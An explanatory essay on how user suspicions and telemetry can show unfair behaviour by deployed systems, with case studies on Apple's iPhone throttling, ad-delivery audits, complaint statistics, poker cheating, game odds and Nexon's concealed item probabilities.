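# User suspicion and telemetry as evidence that a deployed system behaves unfairly

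## What are users alleging, and what can telemetry show?

People who use games, ride-hailing apps, social feeds and AI models often suspect that the software works against them, for instance by charging them more than other customers, hiding their posts or quietly getting worse. The firms usually deny it. Both sides use telemetry as evidence. Telemetry is the records a system makes of its own operation, such as requests, settings, prices and outcomes. Firms hold most of these records. Users hold fewer and less complete ones, and outsiders can sometimes produce new ones by testing the system.

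Outside measurements showed that Apple was slowing iPhones with worn batteries. Apple then admitted it, and lawyers are still arguing about what the admission means.

### The slow iPhones

In late 2016, owners of the iPhone 6 and 6s reported that their phones were switching off without warning, on the 6s with as much as 30 percent of the charge left. A lithium-ion battery delivers less peak power as it ages, and less still when it is cold or nearly empty. When a demanding app drew more power than the battery could supply, the voltage dropped and the phone shut down to protect itself. Apple included a fix in iOS 10.2.1, an operating system update released on 23 January 2017. According to *Justin Gutmann v Apple Inc* (2026), a judgment of Britain's Competition Appeal Tribunal, the software checked temperature, charge and battery wear, and when a shutdown looked likely it capped the speed of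 the processors or dimmed the screen. 9to5Mac reported Apple's figures of 80 percent fewer shutdowns on the 6s and 70 percent fewer on the 6.

Apple mentioned bug fixes and security in the release notes. In February it added a line about better power management to avoid unexpected shutdowns. It did not say that some phones would run slower.

By September, users of Geekbench, a program that scores the speed of a phone's processor, were complaining about slow iPhones. Poole (2018), who founded the company behind Geekbench, recalls in *iPhone Performances and their Batteries*, a set of slides for Canada's parliament, that the company found no obvious cause and could not reproduce the problem. Given how the feature worked, a test phone with a healthy battery would not have slowed down.

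The rumour that autumn was that Apple was slowing old phones to sell new ones. The evidence was that Google searches for “iPhone slow” jumped whenever a new model came out. Futuremark, the maker of another benchmark program, responded with performance measurements. Its *Is it true that iPhones get slower over time?* (2017) plotted monthly average scores from more than 100,000 results across seven models and found them nearly flat, apart from a very slight fall in processor speed. The company saw “no signs of a conspiracy”, and AppleInsider reported the findings as debunking the rumour.

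In December, a Reddit user called TeckFire noticed that their iPhone 6s was slower than their brother's 6 Plus, an older model. TeckFire replaced its battery and ran Geekbench before and after. The score for a single processor core rose from 1466 to 2526, according to the post, which The Loop (2017) reprinted.

Poole plotted the distribution of about 120,000 scores that users had uploaded for the iPhone 6s and 7, separately for each version of iOS. Under iOS 10.2.0, the 6s scores formed a single hump around the average. Under 10.2.1, four smaller humps appeared at lower speeds, and the pattern was more pronounced under 11.2.0. The iPhone 7 showed no change until 11.2.0, when its plot began to look like that of the 6s under 10.2.1. In a post on the company's site, Poole argued that because batteries wear out gradually and at different times, the change between versions was too abrupt for battery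 wear alone to explain, and that Apple had probably introduced a cap on speed (Geekbench (2017)).

Futuremark missed the slowdown mostly because it looked at averages. TeckFire's phone had lost about 42 percent of its speed. If one phone in ten were in that state (a made-up share, since nobody outside Apple knew the real one), the average would fall by about 4 percent, which is easy to mistake for noise. Futuremark also focused mostly on the iPhone 5s, reasonably expecting the oldest phone to slow the most, but Apple had never applied the feature to that model.

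Apple confirmed Poole's guess on 20 December. In a statement quoted in *Yes, Apple Is Slowing Down Your Old iPhone* (Gray, 2017), it said it had released a feature the year before to prevent shutdowns in the iPhone 6, 6s and SE, and had since extended it to the iPhone 7. Eight days later Apple apologised in an open letter, carried in The Loop's *A message to our customers about iPhone batteries and performance* (2017). It offered cheaper replacement batteries but denied that it would ever degrade a product “to drive customer upgrades”. From March 2018 a new version of iOS left the feature off until a phone had suffered a shutdown, notified the owner when it came on, and let the owner turn it off.

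### What the fines and settlements established

The legal outcomes established less than the sums of money suggest, because in the three cases below no court heard the evidence and ruled on why Apple had acted as it did. In February 2020 France fined Apple €25 million for a deceptive commercial practice by omission, because it had not told owners that the update could slow their phones. Apple accepted the fine as a settlement offered by prosecutors, which spared it a public trial (Fortune, 2020). In Britain, the consumer regulator formed a provisional view and then, in May 2019, accepted undertakings from Apple instead of taking enforcement action, according to the Court of Appeal judgment *Gutmann v Apple* (Green and Snowden, 2024). American owners got the most money, from a fund of between $310 million and $500 million that began paying out in January 2024 (Inferse, *Apple Batterygate Settlement*,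 2026).

A British collective claim, which the consumer campaigner Justin Gutmann brought in 2022 on behalf of iPhone owners, may still get that far. According to the Competition Appeal Tribunal, he now accepts that the phones and batteries were not defective, that introducing the feature was not in itself an abuse, and that Apple did not slow the phones to make people upgrade. He argues that Apple kept owners ignorant to protect its reputation and to avoid paying compensation.

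Apple also says it stayed silent because it had not yet gathered full data on how the feature performed in ordinary use, and wanted feedback from people whose expectations it had not influenced. This reason has some merit, since complaints about the effects did increase after Apple described them. But the tribunal could not see why missing data should have stopped Apple from explaining the feature's purpose or offering people a choice, and it let most of the claim proceed. It struck out the parts about phones that came with the feature already installed and about the optional version from March 2018.

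The answer is presumably in Apple's internal documents, most of which have yet to come out. According to the transcript of a June 2026 hearing, the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Mr Justin Gutmann v Apple Inc* (2026), the two sides still had to argue over what Apple must disclose and expected a trial in mid-2028. Gutmann's barrister complained that Apple had marked even a newspaper article as confidential, and that he was not allowed to say the word "throttle" in open court.

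### Four claims in one accusation

The complaint “Apple is slowing down my phone” contains or implies four claims, about effect, cause, intent and disclosure. The first is that some iPhones ran slower than before. The second is that the slowing came from Apple's software and its response to worn batteries, not from heavier apps or the owner's imagination. The third is that Apple intended the slowdown, and the fourth is that nobody told users about it.

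Geekbench's data established that the effect existed. They did not show how common it was, because people choose to run a benchmark, and someone with a slow phone has more reason to run one. The data nearly established the cause. The plots suggested a change in iOS, and the result of replacing the battery suggested that the battery was involved. The link between the two, which Poole took from another Reddit user, was an informed guess until Apple confirmed it. TeckFire correctly guessed that Apple was slowing phones, but wrongly thought the purpose was to make the charge last all day.

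The benchmark data can't show what Apple intended. The humps would look the same whether Apple wanted to prevent shutdowns or to sell phones. Apple plainly meant to cap the processors and has never denied it, but people disputed the purpose. Gutmann's concession that the purpose was not to force upgrades is decent evidence, because he had the most to gain by proving the opposite. Still, a concession in a lawsuit is not a finding, and he made it before seeing most of the internal documents.

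Once people knew what the software did, they could check the claim that Apple hadn't told users by comparing the software with its release notes, without a benchmark. The French fine was about this claim, and the British case now centres on it. The claim also matters to the upgrade theory. Poole observed in the Geekbench post that an owner who knows nothing of the cap will think “my phone is slow so I should replace it”, when a new battery would do. Apple's silence could therefore have sold phones even if nobody there designed the feature for that, a possibility that wasn't part of the rumour.

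In the cases that follow, each verdict of "confirmed" or "refuted" applies to only one of the four claims and leaves the others open. For example, Futuremark's averages were good evidence that Apple had not slowed every old phone, but the press wrongly took them to refute any deliberate slowing. The averages could hardly be used to test the theory about Apple's motive.

### Three kinds of unfairness

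Accusations also differ in what they call unfair, and this decides what evidence would count.

Some people allege that a system treats them differently from others. Checking this requires comparing what different people get under the same conditions. Poole made a small comparison of this kind for the Canadian parliament, whose members wanted to know whether Canadians had fared worse than Americans. He compared 192 Canadian and 1,580 American results from the iPhone 6s under iOS 11.2 and found similar distributions. With only 192 Canadian results, he could have missed a modest difference.

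Others allege that the service is worse than the firm promised. They need to identify a promise, because a phone can become measurably slower without its maker having broken any promise about its speed. Gutmann at first argued that the slowed iPhones were "substandard". The tribunal asked what standard they had fallen below, and found that he had not put forward facts to support a legal claim on that basis, as Green and Snowden recount. He dropped the argument.

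A third accusation is that the system steers people toward the firm's own ends. The rumour about forced upgrades was of this kind, but *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes a much clearer example. American Airlines built SABRE, a reservation system that travel agents used to book flights on many carriers. American's staff learned that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, and they chose ranking rules that favoured American's own flights. Agents and competitors noticed that the top result was often longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president, Robert Crandall, testified to Congress that favouring American's flights was the competitive reason for having built the system. His testimony established intent, which agents could not have done by comparing flights on a screen. In 1984 the US Civil Aeronautics Board made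 reservation systems disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, sorts such problems in a similar way. It distinguishes discrimination, which earlier studies had found in advertising systems, from distortion, which they had found in search. One complaint can easily fit more than one category.

### Records, experiments and audits

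Server-side records are telemetry that the firm holds and users normally cannot see. They can show what the system did for everyone, but only as far as the firm logged it. An outsider has to trust that the firm's extract is complete, and the records may contain errors the firm has not noticed. Client-side records are the logs, receipts and transcripts that users have on their own devices or in their accounts. They show what one person received, but not what other people received or why.

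In an A/B test, a firm randomly assigns users to different versions of its product. The random assignment lets it see how the version affects outcomes, but only those it measures. Users seldom know they are in a test. Two friends who are shown different prices may be seeing the result of chance rather than a judgement about either of them. Poole's comparison of iOS versions was weaker than an A/B test because owners chose when to update, but the sudden appearance of several new humps made it hard to believe that their choices were the explanation.

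An outside audit is a planned test of a system by people who do not run it. Economists at the US housing department developed the method in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination by landlords. In a later variant, researchers sent employers equivalent résumés under names such as Emily and Lakisha and compared the replies. Sandvig and colleagues proposed auditing internet platforms in a similar way. Urman et al. (2024) cite a distinction between audits of how an algorithm works and audits of its output. Outsiders without access to the code can mostly audit only the output, so their evidence is stronger about effects than about causes.

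Three forms matter most here:

- A sock-puppet audit uses test accounts that differ in one chosen respect, often with computer programs playing the users. It can show whether that one difference changes the result, but not whether real people, with their long and messy histories, get the same treatment. Many platforms also forbid fake accounts.
- In a crowdsourced audit many volunteers make the same request at about the same time. It can show that real users get different results at the same moment; it cannot easily show why, because the volunteers differ from one another in so many ways.
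- Data donation means that users give researchers their own records, often after obtaining them from the firm. These can show what happened to people in ordinary use over months or years, but not what happened to those who did not donate, and with no random assignment it is hard to work out causes from them.

The scores Poole plotted were close to donated data, because owners had run Geekbench on their own phones and the app had uploaded the results to a database that Apple did not control. The database received between 0.4 and 1.1 million results a month across all devices.

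## How much does a wave of complaints prove?

A wave of complaints is evidence of a fault only to the extent that people complain more when there is a fault than when there isn't. Statisticians express this as a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the complaints if there is a fault divided by their probability if there isn't. When the ratio is 1, the complaints prove nothing, however many there are.

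Suppose a hypothetical service has a real fault in 5 percent of weeks, and complaints surge in 80 percent of the faulty weeks and 20 percent of the sound ones. Over 1,000 weeks, complaints would surge in about 40 of the 50 faulty weeks and 190 of the 950 sound weeks. Only 40 of the 230 surges would coincide with a fault, so a surge more than triples the probability of a fault, from 5 percent to about 17 percent, but a fault is still unlikely.

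Further evidence is easier to add if we use odds instead of probabilities. The odds of a fault start at 1 to 19. A surge is four times as likely in a faulty week, so it raises the odds to 4 to 19. Suppose an engineer then finds a pattern in the logs that is 20 times as likely if there is a fault. The odds become 80 to 19, a probability of about 81 percent. Without the surge, the same logs would have left the probability at about 51 percent. The logs are the stronger evidence, but the complaints still add about 30 percentage points.

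This multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that neither makes the other more likely, in both faulty weeks and sound weeks. Surges on three forums usually fail this condition because people read each other's posts. Counting them as three separate surges gives 77 percent, but if the second and third only echoed the first, the right answer is still 17 percent.

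A surge of complaints works like a test. Its false-alarm rate is how often a surge occurs when nothing has changed, and its power is how often one occurs when there has been a change of a given size. In the example these are 20 and 80 percent. The likelihood of a fault after a surge depends heavily on the false-alarm rate. It would be 46 percent if that rate were 5 percent, but only 8 percent if the rate were 50 percent. Outsiders seldom know the real rate, but there is research on what raises it.

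### Why people complain when nothing has broken

Chance alone produces sincere complaints. Suppose an AI model randomly fails 20 percent of its tasks, and a million people use it every day. The chance that someone's first five tasks of the day all fail is 0.2 to the fifth power, or 0.00032, so about 320 people will have that experience each day. Each of them may honestly report that the model got much worse overnight.

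If the failure rate had doubled to 40 percent, about 10,240 users would have had five failures in a row, or 32 times as many. So five failures in a row would be strong evidence if they happened to a user whom an investigator had picked at random. They are weak evidence when reported on a forum, because users who had a bad morning choose to post about it, and there would be at least a few hundred such users either way. A reader would need to know how many people had the streak and how many had an ordinary morning, which usually only the firm's server-side records show.

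People also misjudge what chance looks like. They expect a short sequence to resemble the long-run average, so they see a pattern in an ordinary run of bad luck, whether it comes from an AI model or from a game that displays a 90 percent chance to hit. The best-known example is the "hot hand" in basketball. In 1985 the psychologists Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky reported that 91 of 100 fans thought a player was more likely to score after making two or three shots than after missing two or three. The researchers found no such effect in professional games or in a shooting test with 26 university players, and concluded that the fans were seeing patterns in random results.

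But Miller and Sanjurjo explained in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?* (2019) that the psychologists had made a subtle mistake of their own. When a fair coin is tossed three times, six of the eight possible sequences contain a toss that follows a head. In those six, the share of such tosses that are also heads averages 5/12, or about 42 percent, where most people would expect 50. A player who shot no better after a streak of hits than after a streak of misses was therefore doing better than chance would predict. Once Miller and Sanjurjo corrected for this, the original study's conclusion reversed. The fans had been a standard example of people fooled by randomness for about three decades, but they had probably noticed something real. Evidence that chance could have produced a complaint is therefore not enough to show that it did.

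Users' standards also rise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous AI models and choose one, call a tie or say that both are bad. They analysed the 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, that compared models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1 percent, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters became harsher over time, and later newcomers were harsher from their first vote than earlier ones. In the 2024 data, voters who chose a winner picked the stronger model as often at the end as at the start, so it is unlikely that they had simply become careless.

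The voters were interested enough in AI to compare models for fun, so the general public's standards may have moved less. The records also lack the text of the prompts. Chen and colleagues used labels to control for language, topic and difficulty. The rise barely shrank, but people may have asked harder questions in ways the labels don't capture. A drift of under two points a month can explain a steady level of complaints much better than a doubling in a week.

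Publicity can quickly increase complaints. Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, collected 668,063 Reddit posts about AI systems and compared the periods before and after each new model release. Talk of declining performance rose by 9.3 percentage points around the release of OpenAI's GPT-5. Some people had a real loss to report, because OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's default model. But a release also gets many people looking for changes at once, and they will find chance failures as well as real ones.

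### How people explain what they cannot see

Users who notice something odd still have to guess at its cause. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn’t really that close to [her]*, interviewed 40 Facebook users recruited to roughly match the US population in gender, age, race and income. Facebook's News Feed showed each person only some of their friends' posts, but 25 of the 40 did not know this. When they missed a post, they thought they had scrolled too fast or visited too rarely.

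Eslami and colleagues then showed each participant everything their friends had posted, next to what the feed had displayed. Seven people discovered that friends they had thought never posted were posting. One had concluded from a friend's absence that the two of them weren't close. These users had noticed a real effect but wrongly blamed themselves or their friends, so they had no complaint to make about Facebook.

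Fifteen participants knew about the filter, and 12 of them had worked it out by comparing how much they saw of different friends. All seven participants who managed a Facebook page or group were among the 15. Facebook gave page managers figures on how many people each post reached, and the figures varied in a way that suggested a filter. Years of membership made no noticeable difference. People learned much more about the system from having something to compare than from using it for a long time.

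Researchers call users' informal explanations of such systems folk theories. One of Eslami's participants believed that a picture posted without a comment was less likely to reach friends. A later paper from the same project, *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, identified ten folk theories of the feed. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, asked 3,375 people for metaphors that described the Facebook and Twitter feeds, grouped the metaphors into shared theories using a second sample of 1,547, and repeated the grouping with another 1,597. People who share a theory are likely to describe different disappointments in the same words. If a thousand users post that a firm is "throttling" them, their posts may be evidence of a popular theory more than of a common symptom. Expertise protects against this only partly, since *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026)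 finds folk theories among researchers and policymakers as well as lay users.

### When the firm says that users are imagining it

A firm could use this research to dismiss any complaint. Kelley Cotter argues in *Shadowbanning is not a thing* that platforms can exploit their position in roughly this way, and calls it black box gaslighting. Users treat a platform as the authority on its algorithms because it controls the information about them. When the platform contradicts what users have noticed without offering another explanation, they come to doubt perceptions that may be accurate.

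Cotter interviewed 17 Instagram influencers and read their community's online discussions about shadowbanning. The influencers used the word to mean that Instagram was secretly hiding their posts from people who didn't follow them. Their evidence often came from client-side records, such as a statistics page showing that views from hashtags had suddenly dropped to zero. After Instagram said in 2018 that shadowbanning was "not a real thing", some influencers stopped believing in it because they thought Instagram must know best.

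Cotter considers the denial misleading, because Instagram did limit the reach of posts that broke its rules or used certain hashtags. The influencers were complaining about an effect, but Instagram answered by describing how it had designed the system. Some users took this as a denial that the effect existed.

This is good evidence that the denial changed minds, but weaker evidence that any particular influencer was right, since reach can also collapse for ordinary reasons, such as a change in what other people are posting. *Platform gaslighting*, which draws on creators' own testimony, describes how other users can also trigger the platform's penalties by maliciously reporting an account. The word "gaslighting" also suggests intent to deceive, but Cotter accepts that outsiders cannot know what Instagram intended.

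If a firm would deny an accusation whether or not it was true, its denial is no evidence either way. A denial is stronger evidence if it is specific enough for someone to disprove if it is false, such as a statement that the firm served the same model with the same settings to every subscriber between two dates.

### Which complaints deserve more weight

The main weakness of complaints as evidence is that people also make them in weeks when the system is working properly. A complaint is therefore stronger evidence when it includes something that would be hard to produce without a fault.

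*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) is an unusually good example, although its researchers did not set out to complain. They repeatedly gave chatbots the same prompts, asking them to score presidents' actions and possible reforms. On 27 September, the fifteenth day, the interface of Mistral's chatbot changed because the French firm was moving accounts to a new version of the product. In a single step, the average comment on a presidential action grew from 31 characters to 90, the average score for those actions fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and the chatbot's stated confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92.

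The prompts had stayed the same, so harder questions could not explain the difference, and the researchers' own standards did not affect the length of a comment. A random streak is unlikely to have begun on the day of the migration and then persisted. The effect and its date are therefore about as certain as outside evidence can make them. The exact cause is less certain because Mistral did not state which model was behind one of the new version's main options. The difference could have come from a new model or from a new harness, which is the software around a model, including its system prompt, settings, memory handling and tools.

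Few users keep records like these, but they can approximate them by saving some prompts and answers while a system is working well, then rerunning the prompts when it seems worse. Specific complaints are also better evidence than vague ones. A user might say "it feels dumber" because they are having a bad day, but few things other than a fault would explain "since Tuesday it has cut off every long answer at the same point", and other people can check it. A report posted before any rumour or announcement is stronger evidence because neither could have prompted it. User reports led Anthropic to fix problems in its Claude models, so firms have a reason to look for the good ones.

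The most valuable complaints include a prediction that could fail. TeckFire's theory that a worn battery was slowing the iPhone implied that a new battery would restore its speed, and an unchanged benchmark score would have discredited it. Suppose a correct theory passes such a test 90 percent of the time and a wrong one 10 percent. Passing then multiplies the odds by nine. In the invented example, this raises the probability of a fault from 17 percent after the surge to about 65 percent, without any access to the firm's logs.

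### Why silence is weak evidence of fairness

In the same example, a week without a surge in complaints lowers the probability of a fault from 5 percent to about 1.3 percent, because users can tell when a service is broken. A quiet week is much weaker evidence that a service is fair, because users usually cannot tell that other people are getting a better one. If complaints surged in 21 percent of unfair weeks and 20 percent of fair ones, a quiet week would lower the probability of unfairness only from 5 percent to 4.9 percent.

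Job ads are a clear case, since people can't see the ads a platform chose not to show them. When the US housing department sued Facebook over discrimination in housing ads, Facebook said the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's ad delivery system played a part. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, gathered such evidence by spending over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, including several job ads that specified the same audience. Facebook's system delivered ads for lumber jobs to an audience that was 90 percent male and 72 percent white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85 percent female, and the audience for jobs at taxi companies was 75 percent Black.

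The experiments also helped explain why delivery differed. Identical ads reached an audience that was over 55 percent male on a very low budget and under 45 percent male on a high one, apparently because other advertisers were bidding more for women's attention. In another test, Ali and colleagues made photographs over 98 percent transparent, so people saw a blank white square but the file still contained the picture. Delivery still differed between stereotypically male and female pictures. Viewers could not have been reacting to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook was probably classifying the images automatically and predicting who would be interested in them.

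This skew could have arisen without anyone at Facebook wanting women to miss lumber jobs, and the experiments are no evidence that anyone did. They covered only the ads that Ali and colleagues bought, so they cannot show how skewed job ads were in general. But they showed that a large difference in treatment could exist without the people it disadvantaged, or even the advertiser, having any sign of it.

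In a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Facebook's parent company Meta agreed to reduce such skews in housing ads, and later extended the change to job and credit ads. Meta's system compares the audience an ad actually gets with the audience eligible to see it, then adjusts the bids it places on the advertiser's behalf. If men account for half of the eligible views but 40 percent of the actual ones, the "variance" is 10 percent. The settlement requires a gender variance below 10 percent for 91.7 percent of housing ads with at least 1,000 views.

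Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the same ads with and without Meta's mitigation system. The system reduced the variance but raised the cost of reaching each person, so a given budget reached fewer people. The settlement permits this because it counts views rather than individuals. A platform can therefore meet the target by showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group or repeatedly to the same people in the other. Someone who misses a job ad for this reason is no more likely to complain than someone who missed one before the system was introduced.

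The official reviewer could miss the problem too. Meta proposes and pays the reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, subject to the Justice Department's consent. Every four months Guidehouse receives summary figures from Meta, recalculates the variance and compares it with the target. Imana and colleagues point out that Guidehouse runs no test ads and gets no information about costs.

Meta's system does not cover education ads. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* extended outside audits to them, and notes that such audits depend on the platform's summary reports of whom an ad reached. Those reports do not give race, so auditors have to infer it, and their errors make a skew look smaller than it is. If 70 percent of an ad's audience is Black and the auditors misclassify one person in five in each group, they will measure the Black share as 62 percent. A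 milder skew could be lost in the noise, and then neither the audit nor user complaints would reveal it.

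## Are games rigged against their players?

Accusations against games are often about probabilities, so anyone with enough records can test them by comparing outcomes with the odds. Whether players could do this depended mostly on who held the records. Online poker players had their own records and used them to catch cheats after a site had said it could find none. Buyers of random items in a Korean game had too few records and learned the odds only when the publisher released them. In disputes over matchmaking in Call of Duty and "momentum" in EA's football games, nearly all the evidence still comes from the companies.

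### Accounts that could see the cards

In Texas hold 'em poker, each player has two private cards and bets on how they combine with five shared ones. Poker sites let players save hand histories on their own devices. These files record the bets in each hand the player played and any private cards shown at the end. Regular players loaded them into software to study their opponents.

In September 2007, an account called Potripper won a $1,000-entry tournament on the poker site Absolute Poker. Opponents thought it had played as if it could see their cards. Absolute Poker said it had found no evidence of cheating. When one of the losers asked for the hand history, the company sent a much fuller file, apparently by mistake, containing every player's private cards and IP address, and a record of who had been watching the table.

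The economist Steven Levitt described on the Freakonomics blog what players found in it. Potripper folded the first two hands. An observer then joined the table, and for the next 20 minutes Potripper never folded before the shared cards appeared. The first time it did, an opponent held a pair of kings. Players traced the observer to the servers that hosted the site. Absolute Poker then admitted that an insider was responsible, and its regulator, the Kahnawake Gaming Commission, fined it $500,000.

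Players at UltimateBet, a site under the same ownership, had no such file, so they relied on win rates calculated from hand histories. A win rate is the average profit per 100 hands, measured in big blinds (the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Luck makes it vary a lot. Suppose an honest expert wins 10 big blinds per 100 hands in the long run, and results for 100 hands have a standard deviation of 100. Over 3,000 hands, or 30 blocks of 100, the standard deviation of the average is 100 divided by the square root of 30, or about 18. The expert would usually finish between losing 26 and winning 46 big blinds per 100 hands.

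An account that won 150 would be almost eight standard deviations above the expert's long-run rate. Under a normal distribution, the chance of this is about 1 in 100 trillion, so it would be very unlikely to happen by luck even once in a million accounts. Large wins and losses are more common in poker than a normal distribution implies, so the exact figure is unreliable, but the result would still be unusual after any reasonable correction.

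A win rate can show that accounts win too much, but it is weaker evidence of why, because partners who secretly tell each other their cards would also win too much. The accounts' play was better evidence of the cause, because they folded good hands when an opponent had a better one and called with poor hands when an opponent was bluffing.

The commission concluded that cheating at UltimateBet lasted from May 2004 to January 2008. It named Russell Hamilton, a former world champion, as the person mainly responsible, and fined the company $1.5 million. But its findings did not support the more common complaint that poker sites rig the deal.

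### Shuffled cards and hit chances

Players of Magic: The Gathering Arena, the online version of a trading card game, complain about how the game deals cards. A typical deck has 60 cards, about 24 of them lands, which produce the resource needed to play the others. A player who draws too few or too many lands can lose without making a mistake.

Arena writes a log of each match to the player's computer, and fans wrote programs that collect these logs. In 2019 a player named Douglas Johnson posted on Reddit an analysis of shuffles in more than a million games. He reported departures from a fair shuffle, including a link between a card's place in the saved deck list and its position after the shuffle. He thought a programming error could explain the departures.

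A shuffling program can easily favor some orders over others by mistake. The correct method fills one position at a time, choosing at random from the cards that remain. A common mistake is to choose from the whole deck at every step. With three cards, this gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely sequences of choices but only six possible orders. Since 27 isn't divisible by six, some orders must come up more often.

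The large number of games made small errors visible. If the top card should be a land 40 percent of the time, the observed share will usually fall between 30 and 50 percent over 100 games, and between 39.9 and 40.1 percent over a million, by chance alone. The pooled logs could therefore clearly show a bias of half a percentage point, which no individual player could notice. An error that depends on the order of a deck list also doesn't target particular players. To test the theory that Arena punishes people who win too much or pay too little, an analyst would have to compare those players' shuffles with everyone else's.

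Arena's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, deliberately introduced one departure from chance and told players about it. In matches decided by a single game, Arena deals more than one opening hand from separately shuffled copies of the deck and favours the one with a more typical share of lands. In a 60-card deck with 24 lands, 22.5 percent of random seven-card hands contain fewer than two lands or more than four. If Arena dealt two hands and always chose the better one, this would fall to about 5 percent. Someone who analysed the logs without knowing the rule would correctly conclude that the hands weren't random, but might mistake this for cheating.

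Other designers have changed the odds in players' favour because true odds felt unfair. Sid Meier, who created the strategy series *Civilization*, said in a talk at the 2010 Game Developers Conference that people testing *Civilization Revolution* were upset when they lost battles at odds of three to one in their favour. They would accept losing one battle at two to one, but not two in a row. Meier's team changed the calculation so that players won battles at three to one, and a recent loss improved their chances in the next battle.

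Jake Solomon, who led the design of the tactical game *XCOM 2*, told the trade site Gamasutra in 2016 that a displayed 85 percent chance to hit was often closer to 95 percent. Fans who studied the code of several Fire Emblem games found that those games average two random numbers and compare the result with the displayed chance. The average falls near the middle of the range more often than a single random number would, so a displayed 90 percent chance is actually about 98 percent, and a displayed 10 percent chance is about 2 percent.

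Players who suspect such games of showing false odds are right, but they usually think the games are rigged against them because they remember their misses. The real odds are better than the displayed ones. The designers have confirmed the effect, its cause and their intent, but in talks and interviews that most players never saw, while the games kept displaying the wrong odds.

### The odds Nexon changed

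A hidden change in the odds matters more when people pay for each attempt. In its online role-playing game MapleStory, the Korean publisher Nexon sold items called Cubes that randomly reassigned the bonus attributes on a character's equipment. Each Cube cost an estimated 2,000 won, or about $1.50, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Nexon fined $8.9m for misleading MapleStory players*.

In January 2024 the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, found that Nexon had repeatedly made the odds worse without telling players. The table combines details of the findings reported by GamesIndustry.biz, TechRaptor and 신, a reporter for the Korean broadcaster JIBS.

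| When | What Nexon did | What it told players |
|---|---|---|
| May 2010 | Launched Cubes with every attribute equally likely | No odds |
| 15 September 2010 | Made popular attributes less likely | Nothing about the change |
| 4 August 2011 to 4 March 2021 | Made some results impossible, such as certain attributes appearing twice on one item | That the odds had not changed, in a notice of August 2011 |
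| 2013 and 2016 | Cut the chance that a "Black Cube" would raise an item to the top grade, which was 1.8 percent at launch | Nothing about the change |

The KFTC also found a false notice in another Nexon game, *Bubble Fighter*. According to the notice, players could get a special card by using an item called a Magic Needle, but anyone who used fewer than six needles had no chance of getting the card.

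A single player could hardly have detected the cuts. At 1.8 percent, a Black Cube succeeds about once in 56 attempts on average. If the chance fell to 1 percent, or once in 100, a player would need to use about 1,850 Cubes to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop, using a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. At 2,000 won each, those Cubes would cost 3.7 million won. Thousands of players pooling their results could easily have used enough Cubes, but before 2021 they had no published odds to compare their results with.

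TechRaptor reports that Nexon published the odds in 2021 after harsh criticism from players, and the KFTC opened its investigation that March. The players' anger proved little about the odds, but it led to a disclosure that gave the regulator something specific to investigate.

The regulator also had evidence of what Nexon knew. Asia Business Daily's *Unfair Probability Items... Nexon Hit with 'Largest Ever' 11.6 Billion Won Fine* reports that Nexon internally instructed staff to delay answering questions, because a quick reply would only bring the customer's next question sooner. Over the same decade, Nexon posted 449 notices that covered even trivial changes but left out the cuts to the odds, 신 reports. At a hearing in April 2026, the KFTC's lawyer cited internal documents about the need to conceal a change. This is much better evidence of intent than players could have got by counting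 results. It shows that Nexon meant to keep players uninformed, but not that every adjustment began as a plan to get more money out of them.

The KFTC provisionally fined Nexon 11.642 billion won, then worth just under $9 million, the largest fine it had imposed under Korea's e-commerce law. The fine was about 2 percent of Nexon's sales of Cubes, which the KFTC put at 537 billion won. Within about a week, Nexon announced that it would stop selling Cubes.

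Nexon sued to cancel the fine, mainly on legal grounds. According to Asia Business Daily's *Nexon Claims "Retroactive Regulation" vs. KFTC Asserts "Consumer Deception"*, it argues that the law did not require publishers to disclose odds at the time, that the KFTC is treating an omission as deception, and that nothing shows consumers were misled. The first argument is serious, because Korea made disclosure compulsory only in March 2024. But it doesn't excuse the 2011 notice or the one in *Bubble Fighter*, because a firm that may keep its odds secret can still mislead people by making false statements about them.

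The Seoul High Court closed arguments twice and planned to rule on 2 September 2026, but reopened the case for a hearing on 28 October (정, 2026, *넥슨 '확률형 아이템' 소송 장기화···28일 다시 법정으로*).

In November 2024 Korea's Supreme Court upheld an order for Nexon to refund one player 5 percent of the 11 million won they had spent, or about 550,000 won, according to The Korea Times (2024). The appeal court had chosen the percentage after considering factors such as the nature of the game and the player's motives for buying, so it doesn't measure how much the changed odds cost. The legal guide Chambers' *Antitrust Litigation 2025* (2025) records that a separate collective mediation led Nexon to pay players about 21.9 billion won, nearly twice the fine.

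Players can check their results against published odds, but the odds themselves can be false. In October 2026, 김 reported in *'랜덤다이스·운빨존많겜' 111퍼센트, 확률형 아이템 균등 확률 거짓 고지로 '경고'* that the KFTC had warned the mobile developer 111 Percent for telling players that items within each grade were equally likely when they weren't. According to Asia Business Daily's *'Zero Winning Probability Until 3rd Draw'*, the publisher of *Grand Chase Classic* had earlier sold equipment through a draw that nobody could win before the third attempt. A single published percentage can't describe those odds, because they change with the number of attempts.

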